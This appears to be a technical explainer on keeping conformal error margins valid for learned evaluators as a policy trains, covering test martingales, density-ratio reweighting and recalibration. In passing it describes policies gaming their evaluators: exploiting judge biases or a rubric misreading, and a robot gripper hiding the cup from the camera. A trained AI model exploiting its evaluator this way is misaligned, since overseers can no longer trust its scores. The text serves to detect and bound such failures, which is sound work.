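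Grading the old policy's answers again, together with the new policy's, separates the effect of training from two other possible causes of low coverage. A margin from 99 calibration rollouts can easily have a realised coverage of 86% before any training, even with its guarantee, and the physicians may have become stricter since calibration. Hiding which policy wrote an answer is difficult, because the medical answers became about three to four times as long during training, and a physician may soon guess which ones are new.

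The test applies only to the checkpoints it samples. A policy that passes at step 200 may fail at step 300, and testing every checkpoint would again require many labels. Developers therefore also look for signals they can monitor with fewer labels.

### Signals that need few labels or none

A panel of other evaluators can stand in for the physicians. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the first and last checkpoints with both the training evaluator and a panel that the policy never trained against. The share of the gain that the panel confirms is then

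Δpanel / Δproxy,

where Δproxy is the rise in the training evaluator's average score and Δpanel is the rise in the panel's. If the evaluator's average rises by 0.20 and the panel's by 0.05, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 1 means that the panel confirms the whole gain, and a negative ratio means that the panel's score fell.

Wan and colleagues advise reporting both gains along with the ratio, because the ratio is unstable when Δproxy is small. The ratio can also stay constant however far coverage falls. In the bell-curve model, the true grade rises by 0.8 for every point of score, so a perfect panel would give a ratio of 0.8 at any stage of training. The difference between the gains is more informative because it equals the rise in average error, measured against the panel.

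Mistakes that the panel shares with the evaluator don't show up in either number. Using models from different companies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and states that even the stronger judge isn't ground truth. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by planting known biases in a judge and observing when a policy starts to exploit them. This is useful for testing a detector, but a planted bias may be easier to find than a natural one.

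Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that requires no other evaluator. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers per question, and measured how much less probability the same policy assigned to these answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The gap is a good cue for when to stop training, but a margin can fail long before the policy stops improving.

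Some tests for a stale margin use only the inputs and need no reference outcomes. A developer can train a classifier to tell old rollouts from new ones, or measure how far each new rollout lies from its nearest neighbours in the calibration set. These tests miss cases like the gripper that only appears to hold the cup. Harmless changes in style also set them off. Training almost always changes a policy's style, so an alarm is weak evidence that the margin is stale.

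### Monitoring that can continue indefinitely

A developer who labels a few random rollouts in every round will want to check the margin after each batch. Ordinary significance tests need a correction when repeated like this, because even if nothing has changed, 100 independent tests at the 1% level have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. *Conformal test martingales* avoid the problem by treating the evidence of a change as a bettor's wealth. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains and extends the method.

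Each labelled rollout first gets a conformal p-value, which is the share of all errors so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new error, with a random correction for ties. If the rollouts are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An error larger than nearly all the earlier ones has a p-value close to 0. The new error then joins the earlier ones for the next comparison, which makes successive p-values independent under exchangeability.

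The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. One bet that Prinster and colleagues use multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p. The factor is 1.48 at p = 0.02 and 0.60 at p = 0.90. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the factor averages 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1. If training has made large errors more common, low p-values turn up more often and the wealth tends to grow. For example, the p-values 0.05, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.40 multiply it by 1.45 × 1.30 × 1.48 × 1.10 = 3.1.

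The developer raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold c. If the rollouts are exchangeable, the probability that this *ever* happens is at most 1/c. This is Ville's inequality. To see why it holds, suppose the bettor stops playing as soon as the wealth reaches c. The game is fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1. Wealth can't be negative, so if the bettor reached c with probability above 1/c, the expected wealth would exceed 1. With c = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues and however often the developer checks.

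In the bell-curve model with a large calibration set, the bet above reaches a wealth of 100 after roughly 50 labels if coverage has already fallen to 78% when the betting starts, and after little more than 20 if it has fallen to 61%. Until coverage changes, a bettor who always backs low p-values typically loses about 4% per label and has about 1% of the starting wealth left after 100 labels. A later change takes longer to detect because the bettor first has to win back these losses. Prinster and colleagues therefore use a strategy that splits the wealth between backing low p-values, backing high ones and not betting.

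They also test a procedure that adds up the evidence from every possible starting time, so earlier losses matter less. It guarantees only a long average wait before a false alarm, so false alarms will eventually occur.

Prinster and colleagues compared the methods on three tabular datasets after a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. With the false alarm probability limited to 1%, the martingales raised an alarm after 115 to 192 observations on average, while a method that tests the miss rate directly needed 475 to 813. This is probably partly because a p-value reflects the size of each error, whereas the miss rate reflects only whether the error exceeded the margin. Testing the miss rate also requires an additional held-out set. Under the weaker guarantee, the martingales' advantage was smaller and disappeared on one dataset.

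An alarm means that exchangeability has probably failed, but coverage may not have fallen. In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients in a way that raised coverage, and the standard martingale still raised an alarm. A developer who only worries about overrated answers can bet only on low p-values, so that a general reduction in the errors shrinks the martingale. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that nothing has changed, because detecting a small change may take more labels than the developer has collected.

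WATCH reweights the calibration errors to match the new inputs, which is meant to prevent alarms about harmless changes. An alarm then means that the reweighting is inaccurate or that the same inputs now have different outcomes. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, Prinster and colleagues attribute it to a change in the outcomes for the same inputs. If both raise an alarm, they attribute it to a change in the inputs too extreme for reweighting. This diagnosis is less reliable for a policy trained against its evaluator, because such a policy will usually set off the input monitor anyway, and the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed at the same time.

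## Can the old calibration set be reweighted to match the new policy?

If the new policy writes some kinds of answer more often than the old one did, a developer can count the graded answers of those kinds more heavily when setting the margin. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to do this while keeping the coverage guarantee. Their method needs no new grades, but it does need the *density ratio* of each rollout,

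w(z) = πt(z) / π0(z),

which is how much more probable the rollout is under the new policy than under the old one.

### The weighted margin

For a new rollout, the developer proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the error and the density ratio of every calibration rollout.
2. Compute the density ratio of the new rollout too, and treat its unknown error as infinite.
3. Divide each of the n + 1 ratios by their total, so that they become shares that add up to 1.
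4. Sort the errors and add up their shares, starting from the smallest error, until the sum reaches 1 − α. The error at that point is the margin q.

If every ratio is 1, each share is 1/(n + 1) and the procedure gives the ordinary margin.

Here is an example with five calibration rollouts and a new rollout whose ratio is 1. The target coverage is 60% because five rollouts are too few to give a finite 90% margin.

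| Error | Density ratio | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.2 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.00 | 0.5 | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 13.3% | 25.0% |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.30 | 2.0 | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| new rollout, counted as infinite | 1.0 | 16.7% | 100% |

The running total passes 60% at the fifth error, so the margin is 0.30. Without weights, it would pass 60% at the fourth error, and the margin would be 0.15. The weights widen the margin because the new policy favours the overrated answers. The margin also depends on the new rollout. If its ratio were 5 instead of 1, the five known errors would reach only 50% of the total, and the margin would be infinite.

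The theorem assumes that the calibration rollouts are independent draws from π0 and that the new rollout is an independent draw from πt. It also assumes that a given rollout has the same distribution of outcomes whichever policy produced it, and that π0 had some chance of producing any rollout that πt can produce. Under these conditions, and with exact density ratios, the bound Y ≥ V − q holds with probability at least 1 − α. The bound still holds if all the ratios are wrong by the same factor, because step 3 cancels it.

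The proof changes one line of the rank argument. Suppose we see all n + 1 graded rollouts without knowing which one is new. If rollout i is new, then πt produced it and π0 produced the others, which has probability equal to the product of all the π0(z), multiplied by w(zᵢ). The outcomes contribute the same factor whichever rollout is new, because they don't depend on the policy. The probability that rollout i is the new one is therefore its share of the total weight, instead of the 1/(n + 1) in ordinary conformal prediction. So the new error is at or below the weighted quantile with probability at least 1 − α, and treating the new error as infinite when computing that quantile can only widen the margin.

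Tibshirani and colleagues point out that, without further conditions, there is no limit on how far weighted coverage can exceed its target, because a single rollout may hold a large share of the total weight.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, using a linear regression with five inputs and about 375 measurements for calibration. To create a shift, the test data were resampled with probabilities proportional to exp(x·β), where x is the list of inputs and β is fixed. KL-penalised training tilts a policy in the same way, with λ times the score in place of x·β. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of the original test data but only 82.2% of the resampled data. Weighting the calibration data by the true density ratios raised coverage of the resampled data to 90.8%.

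A developer who doesn't know the density ratio can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, p/(1 − p) is proportional to the ratio. In the airfoil test, coverage was 91.0% with either logistic regression or a random forest as the classifier. The random forest was sometimes certain that an input was new, which implies an infinite ratio, so the researchers kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. The test was easy, with five features per input and a mild shift.

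### Language models supply the ratio

When the policy is a language model, the developer can usually calculate the ratio instead of estimating it. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. To get w for an old answer, the developer divides its probability under the new model by its probability under the old one. The questions come from the same pool before and after training, so their probabilities cancel. Fannjiang and colleagues note the same advantage in protein design, where the engineer chooses the procedure that generates the new proteins.

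Reweighting also works for a robot or a coding agent. The probability of a whole rollout includes the environment's responses, but each response has the same probability under both policies given the same history, so these terms cancel and leave only the ratios for the policy's own actions. If a language model reasons at length before it answers, the developer should compute the ratio for the reasoning and the answer together. The probability of the answer alone is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, which nobody can compute.

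The probabilities have to match how the developer sampled the rollouts. Many samplers discard improbable tokens. If the new policy produces an answer with a token that the old sampler always discarded, the old policy had no chance of producing that answer and the theorem doesn't apply.

Long rollouts are a more serious obstacle, because the token ratios multiply. In the earlier example of a 500-word answer, training raises the share of technical terms from 10% to 15%, so each technical term multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each other word multiplies it by 0.94. An old answer with the usual 50 technical terms has a ratio of about 0.004, while one with 75 has a ratio of about 450. Old answers with 75 technical terms are extremely rare, so a calibration set is unlikely to contain any, although the new policy writes them routinely.

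### How many labels are left?

A common rule of thumb for the loss of information is the *effective sample size*,

n̂ = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The five rollouts in the table above have an effective sample size of about 3.5. Tibshirani and colleagues checked the rule for calculating this size, n̂, on the airfoil data. Coverage with weights varied more between splits than coverage without a shift. It varied almost exactly as much as the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction with only n̂ calibration cases.

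In the bell-curve model of judge and grades, w is proportional to exp(λV) and the scores have a variance of 1 + σ². The average of exp(λV) is then exp(λ²(1 + σ²)/2). Dividing its square by the average of exp(2λV) gives, for a large set,

n̂ = n · exp(−λ²(1 + σ²)).

The table uses σ = 0.5, a calibration set of 1,000 rollouts and a 90% target. The second column is the margin that would give exactly 90% coverage under the new policy.

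| λ | Correct margin | Effective sample size | New rollouts with an infinite margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1,000 | none |
| 1 | 0.89 | 287 | about 0.01% |
| 2 | 1.14 | 7 | about one in six |
| 4 | 1.64 | practically 0 | over 90% |

The correct margin grows only moderately as λ increases, but the old data soon contain too little information to estimate it. At λ = 2 the effective sample size is about 7, and the ordinary method needs at least nine labels to give a finite 90% margin. An effective sample size of 100 would require about 15,000 graded answers in the old set at λ = 2 and about 49 billion at λ = 4. A better judge hardly helps, because the loss of effective sample size depends on how far the scores have moved. An almost perfect judge would raise it only from 7 to 18 at λ = 2.

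The effective sample size can also be misleading when computed from the calibration rollouts. At λ = 2 it will usually come out several times larger than 7, because the rare rollouts with the largest ratios are mostly missing from the set. At λ = 4 the formula can't return less than 1, whatever the data. The share of new rollouts with an infinite margin is a better warning, since it uses the new policy's own rollouts.

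Infinite margins always contain the outcome, so they count towards the guaranteed 90% coverage. If one rollout in six has an infinite margin and overall coverage is exactly 90%, the finite margins cover only 88% of their outcomes. At λ = 4, nearly all the finite margins could miss the outcome without violating the theorem. A developer should therefore report the coverage of finite margins separately.

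Best-of-n sampling is much easier to correct for. It makes no answer more than n times as probable as before, so no ratio exceeds n. For best-of-16, the ratio is 16F¹⁵, where F is the share of answers with a lower score. A set of 1,000 rollouts then has an effective sample size of about 121, and practically no new rollout gets an infinite margin.

### One round of feedback

So far the new policy has been independent of the calibration errors. The protein engineer of the previous sections can't rely on this, because the same measurements train and calibrate the predictor. Fannjiang and colleagues still ask which of the n + 1 cases is the new one, but they change the ratios. If measurement i were the new case, the engineer would have trained on all the others plus the protein that is now called new. That training set would have produced a different predictor and therefore a different distribution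 of designs, and the ratio for case i uses that distribution.

Because the new protein's fitness is unknown, the calculation has to be repeated for every value it might take. Done directly, this requires training n + 1 predictors for each possible value. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression, and for Gaussian processes, each prediction is a linear function of the unknown fitness, so n + 1 predictors are enough in total. There is no such shortcut for a language model policy, so a developer would have to repeat the whole reinforcement learning run n + 1 times for each grade the new answer might receive.

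Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on two fluorescent proteins that differ at thirteen positions. Earlier researchers had measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations, so every design had a known outcome. In each trial, Fannjiang's team trained a ridge regression on 96, 192 or 384 random variants and drew one design with probability proportional to exp(λ · predicted brightness). They ran 2,000 trials per setting, with λ between 0 and 6. Coverage for blue fluorescence stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%.

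Most random variants had a brightness below 0.5, while at λ = 4 and above many designs reached about 1.5. But the intervals also widened. At λ = 4 with 96 measurements, and at λ = 6 with 96 or 192, many contained the entire range of brightness in the data. The simpler weights of Tibshirani and colleagues, which ignore the feedback, often gave even wider intervals, although the difference shrank with more data or a smaller λ.

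A wider interval can cancel the gain from a better design. For red fluorescence, optimising harder by raising λ above 2 increased the predicted brightness but made the lower end of the interval less likely to exceed the brightness of one of the original proteins. An engineer would therefore have obtained fewer designs that were demonstrably brighter than that protein. For blue fluorescence, the chance kept rising as λ increased.

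With more data, an engineer can set aside a separate calibration set, which makes the ordinary density ratio correct again. Fannjiang and colleagues did this for the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They had about 8.5 million labelled sequences, trained a neural network on all but a million, and calibrated on 10,000 of the rest. Coverage was very close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7. The share of infinite intervals was near zero up to λ = 4 but exceeded 17% at λ = 7. They got their test designs by filtering the other 990,000 sequences to match the new distribution, which left several thousand at λ = 1 and fewer than ten at λ = 7.

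This second experiment is closer to the evaluator case, because a developer can usually set aside graded rollouts. Its calibration set was far larger than physicians could supply, yet a sixth of the strongest designs still had no usable interval.

### Several rounds of feedback

Developers usually update a policy many times, and data from each round may shape the next. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend the argument to this case. Let f be the joint probability density of all the cases in the order in which they occurred. The share of case i is then

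(sum of f over all orderings with i last) / (sum of f over all orderings).

With one round and an independent calibration set, the only part of the ordering that matters is which case is new. Over several rounds, each policy depends on the data before it, so the same cases in a different order would have produced different policies. Different orderings can therefore have different probabilities. With exchangeable data, all orderings are equally probable and the formula reduces to 1/(n + 1).

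The theorem holds for any f, but it is less helpful than the paper's title suggests, because to use it a developer has to know f, or at least the relative probability of the orderings. Twenty labelled cases and one new one can be ordered in about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways.

If the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, the factors for the outcomes cancel and only the policies' probabilities remain. The first n cases all come from the starting distribution, so their order doesn't matter, and the calculation has (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t) terms after t rounds. With n = 100, there are 101 terms after one round, about a million after three and 11.6 billion after five. To shorten the calculation, Prinster and colleagues keep only the factors for the d most recent rounds. With d = 2, the fifth round needs 104 × 105 = 10,920 terms. The result is an approximation, so the theorem no longer guarantees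 coverage.

In experiments on the fluorescent proteins with 32 initial measurements and ridge regression, coverage with d = 2 stayed above the target in all five rounds, while the one-round method fell below it in rounds two, three and four. With a neural network and 32 measurements each for training and calibration, d = 3 and d = 4 both maintained coverage for ten rounds and performed almost identically, which suggests that older rounds matter little. But some intervals were infinite unless the researchers also limited how strongly the policy could favour particular proteins.

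They also ran 70 rounds of active learning, in which a model requests labels for the inputs it is least certain about. Their method with d = 3 kept its coverage while the competing methods lost theirs, and its intervals narrowed in later rounds. In all these experiments, the researchers labelled each new case and added it to the training or calibration data, so the results are not evidence that a fixed calibration set can stay valid for 10 or 70 rounds.

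For a language model, even the short version would require the probability of each rollout under the policies that training would have produced if the earlier data had come in a different order. Those policies don't exist, and training them would cost far more than collecting new grades. The practical alternative is to keep the calibration rollouts out of both training and checkpoint selection. Each rollout can then be weighted by the ratio of its probability under πt to its probability under π0, however many rounds separate the two policies.

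### Predicting the outcome before the rollout

A related line of work predicts how well a new policy will do in a given situation before it acts. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) studies the simplest version, in which a policy sees a situation x, takes one action a and receives an outcome y. The interval must be computed when only x is known. Because the new policy takes different actions in the same situation, the distribution of outcomes given x changes, although the distribution given x and a doesn't. The density ratio therefore has to depend on both x and y, and estimating it requires a model of how outcomes depend on actions.

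In a simulation with four possible actions and 5,000 calibration cases, coverage of ordinary 90% intervals fell to 87% and then 85% as the new policy moved away from the old one. The weighted intervals covered between 90% and 91%, and their average width rose by only about a tenth. On a dataset of website recommendations, the ordinary method's coverage was too high, at 96%, while the weighted method's stayed between 89% and 91%. Taufiq and colleagues stress that the two policies must overlap enough, as they did by design in these experiments.

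They also extend a bound on how much coverage can fall when the ratios are wrong. The drop is at most half the ratios' average absolute error over the old policy's data. An average error of 0.2, a fifth of the true ratios' average of 1, could lower coverage by up to 10 percentage points and double the miss rate of a 90% interval.

When rollouts have many steps, the density ratio is again a long product of action ratios. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) predicts the discounted sum of all future rewards, in which a reward h steps ahead counts γʰ times as much as an immediate one. It uses only the first k steps of a recorded segment and fills in the remaining rewards from a learned model, so the density ratio contains only k action ratios. Instead of weighting the errors, it draws calibration segments with probabilities proportional to their density ratios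 and combines the intervals from many such draws.

For a large calibration set, coverage falls short of the target by at most

½ · (average error of the ratios) + √(2Lγᵏ · error of the learned model),

where L is the maximum density of the true returns. A larger k reduces the reliance on the learned model but makes the ratios harder to estimate. In two small simulations with γ = 0.8 and k from 1 to 5, coverage was close to 90%, and larger k gave wider intervals. It was also close to 90% on Mountain Car, a standard control problem. The policy changes were small. In one simulation, for example, the probability of leaving the first of two states rose from 0.4 to 0.5.

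The approach is hard to transfer to an evaluator that grades a finished answer. There is no reward until the end, so after k tokens the whole outcome would come from the learned model. The developer would then be calibrating one learned evaluator against the predictions of another.

### Does the same rollout still have the same outcome?

Weighting by density ratios requires that a rollout's outcome doesn't depend on which policy produced it. This condition nearly holds when physicians read a whole answer and grade it by a fixed rubric, or when a laboratory measures a protein. Whether it holds in other cases often depends on how much of the rollout z includes.

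In the example of the gripper that hides the cup from the camera, 5% of the images that appear to show a grasp were failures under the old policy, and 60% are failures under the new one. If these images are equally common under both policies, density ratios computed from the images alone are all 1, so reweighting by them leaves the margin unchanged.

Suppose the developer has also logged the commands sent to the arm, which distinguish the real grasps from the false ones. The false grasps have a ratio of 0.60/0.05 = 12 and the real ones a ratio of 0.40/0.95 = 0.42. After weighting, failures make up 60% of the calibration set, and the margin rises from −0.05 to 0.95. The lower bound on the outcome is now 0, which is uninformative but correct. The detector still takes only the image as input, and the commands are used only to calculate the ratios. Keeping complete logs therefore keeps the margin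 valid even when the evaluator can't use them.

Developers can avoid the long product of token ratios by describing the rollout in less detail. Tibshirani and colleagues show that this is valid when only one low-dimensional factor has changed and everything else, given that factor, is distributed as before. The ratio for the factor then equals the ratio for the whole input. A clinic that sends the same policy more cardiology questions than before could therefore weight by subject alone.

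The judge's score is enough for reweighting at the exact optimum of KL-penalised training, where w is exp(λV) apart from a constant for each question. Actual training stops well short of that optimum, and some tricks are easier to learn than others, so answers with the same score can need different weights. If answers that score 0.9 were mostly sound under the old policy and now mostly exploit one misreading of the rubric, weighting by score would miss the change completely.

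Sometimes more detail doesn't help, because the outcome itself depends on the policy. The process reward models discussed earlier predict how often a language model will finish a partial solution correctly. Training changes that frequency for the same partial solution, so the old labels are wrong for the new policy and reweighting can't correct them. The developer has to sample new continuations, which is practical for mathematics problems with an answer key but not when a person has to grade each result.

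The developer can test the assumption on a sample of graded rollouts from the new policy. They compute the weighted margin for each rollout, set aside the infinite margins and count the misses among the rest. An excess of misses doesn't show which condition failed, since inaccurate ratios and changed outcomes can both cause it. Even with accurate ratios, the finite margins may miss more than 10% of the time if many other margins are infinite.

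## Does recalibrating after each round of training restore the guarantee?

Recalibration restores full coverage only for the policy that produced the newly graded rollouts. That is enough if training has ended, but if it continues, the developer has to keep collecting new labels or find a way to make the margin valid for the next policy.

### Calibrating a finished policy

Suppose a developer stops training, freezes both the policy and the judge, and computes a new margin from freshly graded answers to questions that played no part in training. The calibration answers and all later answers come from the same policy, so the rank argument applies unchanged and the bound holds at least 90% of the time on average. The developer doesn't need density ratios or any assumption about how the old and new rollouts are related.

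Fresh labels also work where reweighting can fail. For the robot that holds its gripper between the camera and the cup, fresh labels give a valid margin even if nobody logged the arm's commands. That margin is too wide to be useful, but its width clearly indicates a problem with the detector.

The lower bound on true quality can rise even when the margin widens. In the bell-curve model at λ = 2, where λ is the strength of training, the correct margin grows from 0.64 to 1.14. But the average score rises from 0 to 2.5, so the lower bound for an average answer rises from −0.64 to 1.36. In training runs where true quality falls while the score keeps rising, the errors grow faster than the scores, and the bound would tend to fall.

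As before, the new labels must not have helped to choose the policy. If the developer calibrates ten saved versions with 99 graded answers each and wants to release the one with the smallest margin, they can grade another 99 answers from the chosen version and use only those for its margin, or calibrate every version at a miss rate of 1% instead of 10%. The second method works because the chosen version's bound can fail only if at least one of the ten bounds fails, and their chances of failure add up to at most 10%. It needs no further labels, but each version's margin is then the largest of its 99 errors. Mahrous and Di Pietro avoid the problem in their algorithms by collecting the calibration data only after fixing the final predictor.

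### The cost of keeping a margin current

If the developer resumes training, the guarantee lapses at the first update, although coverage may hardly change. In the bell-curve model, a margin set at λ = 2 covers 89% of answers at λ = 2.1, 85% at λ = 2.5 and 78% at λ = 3. The drop in coverage depends on how far the policy has moved since the last calibration, so a developer could keep it small by recalibrating often enough. The total variation bound limits the drop without requiring a model of the errors, but it is too loose for long answers.

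The table gives the cost for the first 450 steps of a training run, at five minutes of a physician's time per answer.

| Recalibration | Margins | Labels at 99 per margin | Grading time | Grading time at 999 per margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 450 | 44,550 | 3,713 hours | 37,463 hours |
| Every 25 steps | 18 | 1,782 | 149 hours | 1,499 hours |
| Once, at the end | 1 | 99 | 8 hours | 83 hours |

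Training also has to pause while the physicians grade the answers from step 200. If it continues, the policy will have changed by the time they finish, and the margin will apply only to the old one.

Even with 18 recalibrations, the developer can't assume that all 18 margins cover 90%. Each margin is calculated from its own 99 labels, so its realised coverage varies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the lowest coverage among the 18 will typically be about 84%.

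For many training runs, it therefore makes sense to calibrate only once, at the end. Maintaining a valid margin during training is worth the effort only if something depends on it then, such as a decision to stop or the safety of a robot that acts in the real world while it learns.

### Widening the margin before the update

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a car that plans its route around a pedestrian, using a fixed prediction of the pedestrian's path and a margin r around it. The prediction error is the largest distance at any time between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. Because the pedestrian reacts to the car, a new driving plan changes the errors, which then requires another plan.

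Their method works in episodes. In each one, the car drives by a fixed plan many times, and the observed errors give a conformal margin q. Before the car adopts the next plan, the method widens this margin by an allowance for the pedestrian's reaction:

r(next) = q + S · d.

Here d is the largest change in the car's controls at any moment, and the sensitivity constant S is the furthest the pedestrian's path can move per unit of that change. S exists if the motion of both the car and the pedestrian is *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that a change in the current positions or controls produces at most a proportional change in the next positions.

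The allowance is enough because the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, would follow paths under the old and new plans that differ by at most S · d. The error therefore grows by at most S · d, so if it was at most q under the old plan, it is at most q + S · d under the new one. This holds for any new plan within distance d of the old one, including one that the car chose because of the calibration data. Provided S is correct, the dependence between policy and calibration data that voids ordinary conformal guarantees does not invalidate this bound.

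There is still a circularity, because the size of the change d depends on the new margin, and the new margin depends on d. One solution is to search for the smallest margin that satisfies the equation, which requires solving the planning problem many times. The cheaper solution assumes that the optimal plan is itself Lipschitz in the margin. The allowance is then at most κ times the change in the margin, where κ is the product of the two sensitivities. Replacing S · d with κ · |r(next) − r| and solving for r(next) gives

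r(next) = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r,

r(next) = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

With κ = 0.2, a current margin of 1.0 and a newly measured q of 1.2, the next margin is (1.2 − 0.2)/0.8 = 1.25. It exceeds 1.2 because widening the margin changes the plan, which may increase the errors further. The second formula requires κ to be below 1.

The method also guards against an unlucky calibration set. With a chosen probability of at least 1 − δ, the margin from a particular set of n rollouts covers at least 1 − α of future rollouts. To achieve this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues replace the miss rate α with the stricter

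α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the stricter rate is positive only if n is at least 150. With 1,000 rollouts it is 6.1%, so the method uses the 939th smallest error. The 5% chance of failure applies to each episode separately, and over twenty episodes these chances could add up to 100%. A developer who wants all twenty margins to hold with 95% probability therefore needs δ = 0.0025, which raises the minimum to 300 rollouts per episode.

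### Does the margin settle down?

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that a stable value of the margin exists, and prove that the margin approaches it if κ is below 1/3 and the number of rollouts per episode grows. With a limited number of rollouts, the margin ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of that value, where C is the largest error in estimating q.

The car simulation used 1,000 rollouts per episode and a predictor that, by design, ignored the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. The margin started very wide. With the added allowance, it shrank to about 0.78 and stayed there, the car's costs fell, and coverage remained at the 90% target.

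They also tested recalibration without the allowance. Coverage of the pedestrian's path dropped to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered only when the margin had stabilised. This was probably because the wide initial margin kept the car far away, so the pedestrian hardly reacted and the measured errors were small. With the resulting narrow margin, the car then drove much closer, and the pedestrian reacted more strongly. Recalibrating after every round can therefore fail badly for the next policy if the update is large, even with a thousand fresh labels.

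The second experiment gives weaker evidence for the allowance. One simulated quadcopter flew among five others, with 200 rollouts per episode and κ = 0.6. The first measured q was 1.31 metres, so the rule reduced the initial margin of 8 metres to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth update, the margin was about 1 metre. Coverage stayed above 90%, but recalibration without the allowance didn't lose coverage either, and none of the methods led to a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had been trained to avoid collisions among similar aircraft and hardly changed their behaviour.

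A κ of 0.6 is also above the convergence theorem's limit of 1/3, but the margin still settled. Judging from the proof, this was because the margin mostly shrank in this experiment. Apart from estimation error, each update multiplies the distance to the stable value by at most 2κ/(1 + κ) when the margin shrinks and by at most 2κ/(1 − κ) when it grows. For κ = 0.6 these factors are 0.75 and 3, so the distance falls when the margin shrinks but can triple when it grows.

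Another weakness of the quadcopter experiment is that the researchers computed a separate q for each of the five other aircraft and used the largest. This covers each aircraft at least 90% of the time, but the misses may fall in different rollouts, so all five could stay within the margin in as few as half of the rollouts. Calibrating a single q on the largest of the five errors in each rollout would have fixed this.

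### Could anyone know the constant for a language model?

The value that the formula gives for S grows exponentially with the length of a rollout. If a small disturbance can grow by 10% per step, it can become 117 times as large after 50 steps and about 5 × 10²⁰ times as large after 500. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that such a bound can be far too conservative. They suggest estimating S instead by trying a range of margins and taking the steepest observed change, which adds some probability that the guarantee fails.

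A developer could try the same with a judge. They could measure how much the correct margin rises per unit of √KL between policies at a few checkpoints, then widen the margin by that slope times √KL after each later update and recalibrate less often. This would work perfectly in the bell-curve model, where the slope is a constant 0.32.

Actual judges are unlikely to be so regular. A new driving plan shifts every pedestrian's path a little, while an update to a language model leaves many answers almost unchanged and changes others a lot. Suppose a judge grades 91% of answers correctly and overrates the other 9% by 0.5. Its 90% margin is zero. If an update raises the overrated share from 9% to 11%, the margin has to rise to 0.5, which is half the scale. If the share had started just below 10%, an arbitrarily small increase could have caused the same jump, so no constant multiple of the size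 of the update can bound it.

An estimated slope also reflects only the checkpoints used to estimate it. If training teaches the policy at step 300 to add a certain kind of disclaimer that the judge rewards, a slope estimated from the first 200 steps will not account for the change. Estimating the slope also requires graded answers from several checkpoints, and the method was supposed to reduce the amount of grading. A developer could use an estimated slope to decide when to recalibrate, but it would not support a guarantee.

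### Recalibrating inside the training loop

When an exact check supplies the reference outcome, labels require only computing time. *C-GRPO* uses such labels to recalibrate every 50 steps while a language model trains on mathematics, science and programming problems. The method is designed to save the computation that standard GRPO wastes on easy questions by sampling the same number of answers to every question.

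For questions with a short final answer, the method starts with two samples and doubles the number up to a maximum of 32. At each stage, it scores each distinct answer by the share of samples that gave a more frequent answer. If six of eight samples give 12 and two give 15, then 12 scores 0 and 15 scores 0.75. The method keeps every answer whose score is at or below a threshold and stops sampling when only one is left. In this example, a threshold of 0.7 would leave only 12, while a threshold of 0.8 would keep both answers and require more samples.

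The current policy writes 32 solutions to each of 200 held-out calibration questions, and conformal prediction uses them to set each threshold so that the correct answer stays in the set for a target share of questions, called the target coverage. This target depends on the policy's ability, because the allowed miss rate is the share of calibration questions that the policy fails to solve in 32 attempts, plus five percentage points. On a difficult set of science questions, the target coverage was therefore only 44%.

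The method trained models about as accurate as those from standard GRPO with 32 samples per question, while using 49% to 70% fewer samples. Six recalibrations required 38,400 additional solutions. Generating them took about 7% of total running time in large batches, but 36% to 47% in a test of the released code, which uses smaller batches.

These results show that frequent recalibration is practical when labels are easy to get, but not that it can bound a learned evaluator's errors. The reward comes from an exact check against the answer key or a set of unit tests, so V = Y and there is no evaluator error to bound. The conformal thresholds only control how many solutions the policy writes. Coverage measurements at the checkpoints also don't show how far coverage falls in the 49 steps between them.

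### Reusing the calibration questions

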